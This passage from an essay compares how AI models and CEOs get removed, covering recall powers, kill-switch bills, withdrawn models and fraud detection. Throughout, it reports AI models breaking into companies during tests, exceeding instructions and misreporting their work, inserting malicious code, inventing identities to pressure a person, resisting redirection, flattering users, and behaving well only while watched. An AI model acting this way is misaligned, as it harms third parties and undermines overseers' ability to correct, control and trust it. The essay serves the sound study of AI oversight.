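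Courts and regulators can make a company delete a model. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete the face recognition models it had built from users' pictures. *The New York Times* has asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI models trained on its articles. Under the largest settlement so far, reached in 2025, Anthropic kept its models but agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books and to destroy its copies of the books.

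The EU has made it much easier to challenge AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Such systems have been banned since 2 December 2026, and anyone affected can complain to the authorities or go straight to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Victims of these systems know they have been harmed, but a person whose scan an AI system misread may never find out.

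Judges can also protect an incumbent, as in the California ruling for Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon.

### The European power to recall a model

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it may ask a developer to comply with the law, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Its AI Office may hold a formal dialogue with the developer first. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

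By late November, the Commission had not used its power to withdraw a model. Its first step, on 29 August, was to request information about safety, outside testing and monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers aren't good enough, it can evaluate a model itself. On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, a spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026) considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents, in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

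On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents but that her staff lacked an overall picture and had learned of some from the press. She also said the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

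To get better information, the Commission has added 38 people to the AI Office and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which several campaign groups and researchers object that the law's strictest requirements still depend on what developers report about themselves. They want officials to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

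The Commission's power to recall a model may still be effective, even though four months have passed without a recall. A regulator with new powers would normally start by asking questions, and a developer might fix a model to avoid a recall, just as boards settle with activist shareholders. But it is not yet known what the Commission would do about a model that European hospitals and ministries depended on.

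Other governments have restricted AI services. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks until it had made changes. China requires developers to register public chatbots with the authorities before launch, and officials can order a developer to suspend its service.

### Eighteen days without Fable

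The United States has no comprehensive AI law, but it has removed leading models from the market faster than Europe has. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

The government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards from what it called a trusted partner, which *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies as Amazon. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It said it supported a government power to block unsafe models, as long as that power follows a clear legal process. The department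 let some approved American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls altogether on 30 June.

Lawyers disagree about whether the order was legal. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the legal authority for it plausible and the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether using a model over the internet counts as an export under the department's rules. CEPA, a think tank, points out that the government had reviewed Fable before its launch, then shut it down within 24 hours of a company's complaint.

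The episode shows that a regulator can withdraw one of the best models in the world in an evening, but it is weaker evidence of what regulators would do about a model people had come to rely on. Anthropic had published its safety report on the two models only three days earlier, so customers had probably built little around them, and the order did not affect its older models. C in the replacement formula was therefore small. It is smaller still before a launch, when nobody uses the model. OpenAI held back the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request the same month, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

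Congress is considering more regular powers. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident, and a developer that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A developer whose system made more than $7.3 billion a year in profit would lose less money by paying the maximum fine than by shutting the system down.

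The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). A third bill would leave the kill switch with the developer, so it would not let anyone else step in if the developer failed to act. Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to speed that bill through the Senate in September, asking whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that analyses prescriptions (News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers haven't settled who would pull the switch, what it would turn off or when that would be justified.

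### How the backstops compare

| Backstop | Who can trigger it | What they can see | How fast it works | What they gain or lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shareholder vote | A majority of votes | Audited accounts, share price | Usually once a year | Gain if the CEO is bad |
| Activist or bidder | Anyone with enough money | The same, plus their own research | Months | Gain if the CEO is bad |
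| Shareholder lawsuit | A shareholder, sometimes only a large one | Company records | Years | Usually gain little |
| AI customer | Each customer, for its own use | Results on its own tasks | Days to months | Pays the switching cost |
| Rival AI supplier | Can only offer an alternative | Public behaviour of the model | Weeks | Gains whether or not the model is at fault |
| Lawsuit over an AI model | Someone the model has harmed | Company records | Years | Wins damages, if they can prove harm |
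| AI regulator | Officials | Developers' reports, its own tests | Hours in June 2026, many months in Europe | Gains nothing directly, and gets the complaints |

Shareholders lose money under a bad CEO and gain when she leaves. No party listed for AI is in quite the same position. The public would gain if a dangerous model were retired, but it has to act through a regulator.

Voters can press a regulator to act, roughly as shareholders can press a board, and they care about AI. In a poll that Frazier cites, six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. Uuk reports that, according to voter surveys, concerns about AI and data centres helped the Democrats win both houses of Congress in November. But an election is a poor way to express an opinion about one model, and voters lack anything like the audited accounts that shareholders can consult.

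A developer's own shareholders are the closest match to those who can step in when a board fails to replace a CEO, but they may want the opposite of what the public needs. Suppose that retiring a model two years early would cost the developer $1 billion in profit, that the company is worth $20 billion, and that the model would do $100 billion of harm if it proved untrustworthy. Counting everyone's losses, retirement is worthwhile if the chance of that harm is above 1%. The shareholders can't lose more than their $20 billion, so for them it is worthwhile only above 5%. If the chance were 3%, it would be in their interest to dismiss a board that retired the model.

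Investors don't always defend the product, though. A report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, led to the order against Fable. Amazon also sells its own models, and nobody has shown that it wanted Fable withdrawn.

### Whether AI has better backstops than companies

There is a good argument that outsiders can remove an AI system more easily than a CEO. A CEO can vote her own shares, as Musk did, or hold a majority of the votes, as Zuckerberg does, while an AI system owns nothing and has no vote. Most shareholders have to agree to remove a CEO, but customers can drop an AI system one at a time, and each departure makes the next easier by giving rivals money and experience. A government can act within hours and can reverse itself, and Fable came back after 18 days. A company that dismisses a good CEO by mistake will probably not get her back unless many people support her,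 as 700 did Altman.

Customers seem able to step in when a system has fallen behind or started making visible mistakes, because they can see those problems and leave without winning a vote or a lawsuit.

The case for relying on outsiders is much less convincing when an AI system does excellent work and may have a hidden fault. Customers have no reason to leave, and the developer's shareholders have a reason to keep it. Officials know mostly what developers report. A regulator's intervention could also do more harm than any activist's. An investor who forces out the wrong CEO damages one company, and its other shareholders probably own stock in hundreds more. If a regulator recalled a model that ran 3,000 hospitals, the hospitals would all have to switch at once, competing for the same few engineers and perhaps the same substitute. A government that used the model itself, or feared falling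 behind another country, would have still more reason to wait.

Outsiders can do least about models that a developer uses only internally, which have no customers who could leave. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was testing a model it had not released. The Kill Switch Act covers systems that developers offer to others, and incidents outside structured tests, so it might not have applied to the break-in that prompted it. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a European official's view that the AI Act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. It adds that companies may fight this broad reading in court. Even on that reading, the AI Act would apply only after the harm had begun. Internal models also help build their successors, so a fault might already be in the next version by the time it went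 on sale.

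## Dismissal after severe failure

Boards act much faster once a CEO has visibly done serious damage. If an outsider proved that the hardware chain's CEO had inflated the inventory, the directors who praised her in March would probably dismiss her within weeks. This is a good reason to doubt step 4 of the argument, because overseers who recover their power in an emergency haven't really lost it.

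### Managers blamed for false accounts

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation*, traced all 2,206 people whom the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or the Department of Justice held responsible for misleading accounts. The sample covered 788 enforcement actions between January 1978 and September 2006. By the end of enforcement, 93% had lost their jobs, and companies had explicitly fired most of them. Companies were more likely to oust a manager if the misconduct had cost shareholders more or if the company was better governed. Of the managers, 28% faced criminal charges, and jail sentences averaged 4.3 years.

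The 93% figure has no comparison group. An enforcement case can last five years, and about 12% of CEOs leave each year, so roughly 47% would be gone by then even without a scandal. Ordinary departures are seldom explicit firings, though.

Accounting restatements, in which a company admits that figures it published were wrong, allow a better comparison. Of the companies that restated their earnings in 1997 or 1998, 60% lost at least one top manager within 24 months, against 35% of companies of similar age and size in the same industry. Of the managers who left the restating companies, 85% failed to find a comparable job. The other 40% kept their whole top team for two years, though some of these companies may have been correcting honest mistakes.

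Within three years of a restatement that lowered earnings, 48% of directors had left, compared with 33% at companies with similarly poor performance and 18% at companies that had restated for technical reasons. Directors of companies that had overstated their earnings also lost about a quarter of their seats on other boards.

Estimates of the share of CEOs who lose their jobs after severe misreporting range from 29% to 88%. The 88% comes from Karpoff and colleagues' enforcement cases, which are probably among the worst. It may also be out of date, since most of those cases are from before 2003. According to CPA Practice Advisor, Rajgopal, Amiram and Huang chose to study 237 cases from 2003 to 2015 because the authorities had by then eased the consequences of misreporting.

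### What a disaster does to the threshold

Severe failure ends entrenchment because it raises p, the estimated chance that the incumbent is untrustworthy, far above the replacement threshold. Suppose the overseers of an AI system put p at 3%. The system then causes the kind of disaster that an untrustworthy system would cause in one year out of five, and a trustworthy one in one year out of 1,000. By Bayes' rule, p rises to 86%. Even the dependent and reluctant overseers in the earlier example, whose threshold was 30%, would now replace the system.

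A minor failure has much less effect. If a trustworthy system would fail the same way in one year out of ten, p rises only from 3% to about 6%. That is just above the 5% threshold for an organisation that depends little on the system, and far below the thresholds for the others.

A disaster can also lower the threshold for dismissal. An incumbent loses some of its advantage over a successor when customers stop trusting it. Overseers who were reluctant to dismiss the incumbent may even come to prefer dismissal, because directors who keep a disgraced CEO risk losing their seats.

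### Frauds that nobody finds

These figures describe only managers who got caught. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, estimates how much fraud goes undetected, using the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors, and people looked much harder at their accounts. If, for example, those clients had committed fraud as often as other companies but were caught three times as often, ordinary scrutiny would be finding at most a third of all frauds.

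Dyck and colleagues concluded that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, and that only about a third of frauds are detected in normal times. The true share of undetected fraud could be higher, because even the extra scrutiny of Andersen's clients must have missed some frauds. It could be lower if Andersen had attracted unusually dishonest clients. The University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* puts earlier estimates of the share of companies committing fraud at 10% to 18%, so the 10% estimate is at the low end.

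If a third of frauds are discovered, and 93% of the managers responsible for those lose their jobs, then about 31% of all managers who commit fraud lose their jobs over it. That is an overestimate, because the authorities don't prosecute every discovered fraud. In one survey, 60% of chief financial officers said that companies misreport because they expect nobody to notice.

CEOs can escape discipline more easily in good times. Biggerstaff, Cicero and Puckett studied CEOs suspected of profiting from backdated stock options, which companies had dated in hindsight to a day when the share price was low. These CEOs seem to have avoided discipline while the market was optimistic. When the market then fell, they were more likely to lose their jobs, and their companies were more likely to lose a great deal of value. The hardware chain's CEO might likewise be safe until sales fell.

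Overseers aren't usually the ones who find corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators did more to expose them than investors, auditors or the SEC. People were more likely to speak up if they had access to inside information or stood to make money by doing so.

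### Boeing's fourteen months

Dennis Muilenburg became CEO of Boeing in July 2015, and the company's share price roughly tripled in under four years. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Flight control software had responded to readings from a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing said the aircraft was safe and drew attention to the airline's maintenance and the pilots' actions.

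That December, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. That month, Boeing's board raised the dividend by 20%. On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

In October 2019, Boeing's board kept Muilenburg as CEO but replaced him as chair with another director, David Calhoun. Calhoun said publicly in November that Muilenburg had done everything right. The board removed Muilenburg on 23 December, 288 days after the second crash and 420 days after the first.

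The first crash had seemingly innocent explanations, so it probably didn't raise the directors' estimate of p much. The second made those explanations hard to believe, but by then it was too late to prevent 346 deaths by replacing the CEO.

The board then appointed Calhoun, who had been a director since 2009. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and in March he announced that he would leave. It's hard to say how much of this he was responsible for, but he was an odd choice for directors worried about how the company was run, since he had helped to oversee it for a decade.

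Regulators acted on the plane much faster than the board acted on the CEO. Within three days of the second crash, nearly every country had grounded the 737 MAX, including the United States. American regulators kept it grounded for 20 months, even though airlines had almost 400 in service and couldn't easily get substitutes. An AI system resembles the plane in this respect at least as much as it resembles the CEO. The grounding is good evidence that heavy dependence doesn't prevent overseers from withdrawing a system after an obvious disaster.

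### AI models withdrawn or held back

Developers have pulled AI models after much smaller failures than Boeing's. The table sorts some of the best-known cases by outcome.

| Outcome | System | What went wrong | How long it took | What stood ready |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never released | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Exceeded its instructions and misreported its work in tests | Cancelled the month before launch, with a new version 50 days later | GPT-6 Astra |
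| Paused and returned | Pictures of people in Google's Gemini, 2024 | Drew historical figures inaccurately | Off after three weeks, back after six months | The rest of Gemini |
| Paused and returned | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Researchers found a way around its safeguards | Off within five hours of the order, which the government lifted after 18 days; back after 19 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Permanently removed | Microsoft's Tay, 2016 | Posted abuse | 16 hours, apart from its accidental return | Nothing |
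| Permanently removed | Demo of Meta's Galactica, 2022 | Invented scientific facts and sources | Three days | Nothing |
| Permanently removed | April 2025 update to GPT-4o | Flattered users | Four days | The previous version |

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. Over the weekend, users posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later explained that the update had done well in its usual tests and that users who tried it had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and relied on the good results. Restoring the old version removed the obvious, extreme flattery, but GPT-4o still had a milder tendency to please users, and it remained available until the following year.

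Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the Commerce Department sent its order against Fable and Mythos in a private letter. According to aicentral's *Grounded*, the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, and by 9:59 p.m. software that called either model got an error message pointing to Opus 4.8.

In one case in the Amazon report that prompted the order, Fable wrote code showing how to exploit a software vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. The department then lifted the order.

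If Anthropic's tests are right, the fastest withdrawal of a leading model was also one of the least justified, though Anthropic has an interest in making the flaw sound trivial. The replacement formula suggests why this could happen. The department lost almost nothing by switching the model off, so a small suspicion was enough for it to act. A hospital that used Fable every day would have wanted much stronger evidence.

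### A successor that failed its tests

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission and didn't always report accurately what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations.

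Part of the trouble came from the model's improved persistence. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was less inclined to give up before finishing a job, and OpenAI found it difficult to make a model persistent without also making it overstep. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying there is always "a trade-off".

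Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI had evidently been willing to give up several weeks of sales during a fundraising round and a close race with Anthropic, which counts against the view that developers will release anything that sells.

But cancelling a successor is easier than removing an incumbent, because customers haven't yet built anything around the successor. It also leaves the incumbent in place. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, although the UK's AI Security Institute had found a similar fault in it. In 29.2% of simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra inserted malicious code, without authorisation, into software that others rely on, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds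 and took it anyway. The institute had turned off OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have known it was in a simulation, so the released product is probably safer than that figure suggests.

An overseer who examines new models more strictly than the current one will tend to keep the current one. If successors become harder to control as they become more capable, this could keep an old model in service for years. That might well be the right decision, since a familiar fault can be safer than an unfamiliar one, but the old model would still be in place because no successor was acceptable, as can happen with a CEO when the board rejects every candidate.

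Developers have since restricted training and releases more. In late September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them got onto the internet during training. It had resumed training, with the models' internet access cut off, by the time it released GPT-6.2. On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models and a six-week delay in training the next one, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei described the delay as a precaution, not a response to any particular danger.

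Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the newest unreleased models are more capable and harder to control, and that the public may never get some of them. A developer can still use such a model for its own research, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system in-house doesn't remove the risk.

### Failures that are hard to see

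Tay's abuse, GPT-4o's flattery and the 737 MAX crashes were obvious, so overseers needed no special effort to learn that something was wrong. An AI system's slightly bad advice or concealed actions are more like the two-thirds of frauds that stay hidden.

Companies have been slow to notice or disclose break-ins by their own AI models in 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several that happened during tests. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google did not disclose this until 18 September, after questions from the *Wall Street Journal*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems about a week before OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

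Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) gives more examples. The research lab Transluce discovered that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website in May and June. It told the government on 28 September, but couldn't say with confidence whose agents they were. During a test in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed this in October. As with corporate fraud, victims, journalists or outside researchers often exposed the problem.

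Unlike a company board, the people overseeing an AI system can record everything it does and search the records later. Anthropic went back through 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Anthropic disclosed this nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. But overseers have to know what to look for, and a subtle fault in a hospital's diagnoses wouldn't stand out in the records the way a break-in does.

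### Failures that come gradually

A gradual failure may never produce the jump in p that ends entrenchment. Suppose an AI system has one minor failure a year, and each failure is twice as likely if the system is untrustworthy as if it is trustworthy. If overseers considered the failures together, p would rise from 3% to 6%, 11%, 20% and then 33%, passing even a 30% threshold after four years. Overseers who judged each failure separately would see p rise only from 3% to 6% each time, and would never act.

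Organisations have good reasons not to keep count of an AI system's failures. After each failure, the developer changes the model and can reasonably argue that the old failures no longer apply. Staff also leave. As the organisation comes to depend more on the system, the threshold for replacing it rises too.

In 2013, the Dutch tax authority began using a risk model that learned from past cases to choose which parents' childcare benefit claims officials should check. In the scandal that followed, officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, often over small errors, and demanded repayments that ruined some of them. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was only part of the cause, and much of the harm came from a harsh law and the officials who applied it. No single case was big enough to make the authority stop, and the people it harmed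 had little influence over it.

### Failures that can't be undone

The loss L in the replacement formula includes only future harm. If a fault has already done all the damage it can, replacing the system prevents nothing, however certain the overseers now are that it was untrustworthy. For example, if a hospital's AI system has published patients' records, changing suppliers won't make them private again.

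The threat of dismissal after such harm still deters people. A finance director who has seen others fired and jailed may decide not to falsify the accounts. An AI system with no stake in its job wouldn't be deterred, though its developer might be. When a loss can happen only once, the 93% dismissal rate is therefore less reassuring for AI than for companies, unless overseers will act on a 15% or 20% probability of harm before any occurs.

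Overseers may also need to stop a system while it is causing harm. In a test by the UK's institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious software. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic found the model hard to redirect, even when the company told it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. Anthropic says newer models are less likely to do this. The case suggests that telling a system to change course isn't a safe substitute for being able to switch it off.

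### Whether small failures teach overseers

An optimist would reply that a system capable of a disaster will usually have small accidents first. Overseers will learn from them and tighten their controls, so they will know how to prevent a catastrophic failure before one can happen.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in supports this. The company built a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Weeks later, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, partly for overstepping its authority, the kind of fault the break-in had exposed.

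Detection also got faster. In the Hugging Face incident, the victim noticed before OpenAI did. When a model reached the internet during training on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. But OpenAI then took about two and a half hours to stop the training run, which would be far too slow for some kinds of harm.

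The UK institute's results are much less encouraging. GPT-6 Astra, which looked far safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's new test, carried out the institute's simulated attack in 29.2% of runs, against Sol's 6.3%. Both results could be right, because the tests measure different things. OpenAI may have taught its model to avoid one kind of overreach without making it more respectful of limits in general. If so, the overseers learned too narrow a lesson from the small failure.

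Boeing and its regulator learned less than they should have from the first 737 MAX crash because they had a less worrying explanation available. An AI developer will usually have one too. It can blame a badly configured test, as Meta did when its Muse model broke into another company in August. That explanation may be correct, and fixing the test then seems sufficient, but a model that attacks third parties whenever a test is badly configured is also faulty.

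The optimist has a stronger case for faults that appear in small failures as well as large ones, such as flattery, false statements or ignoring limits. Instead of waiting for a disaster, a customer could write down in advance how many small failures of this kind it will accept before it changes suppliers. A written limit would prevent each failure from being judged on its own and take the decision away from people who have grown fond of the system.

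The reply doesn't work for a system that behaves well only while it has something to gain from looking harmless, as in Christiano's scenario. Such a system would have no small accidents of the relevant kind for its overseers to learn from. Nobody has shown that any current model is like this.
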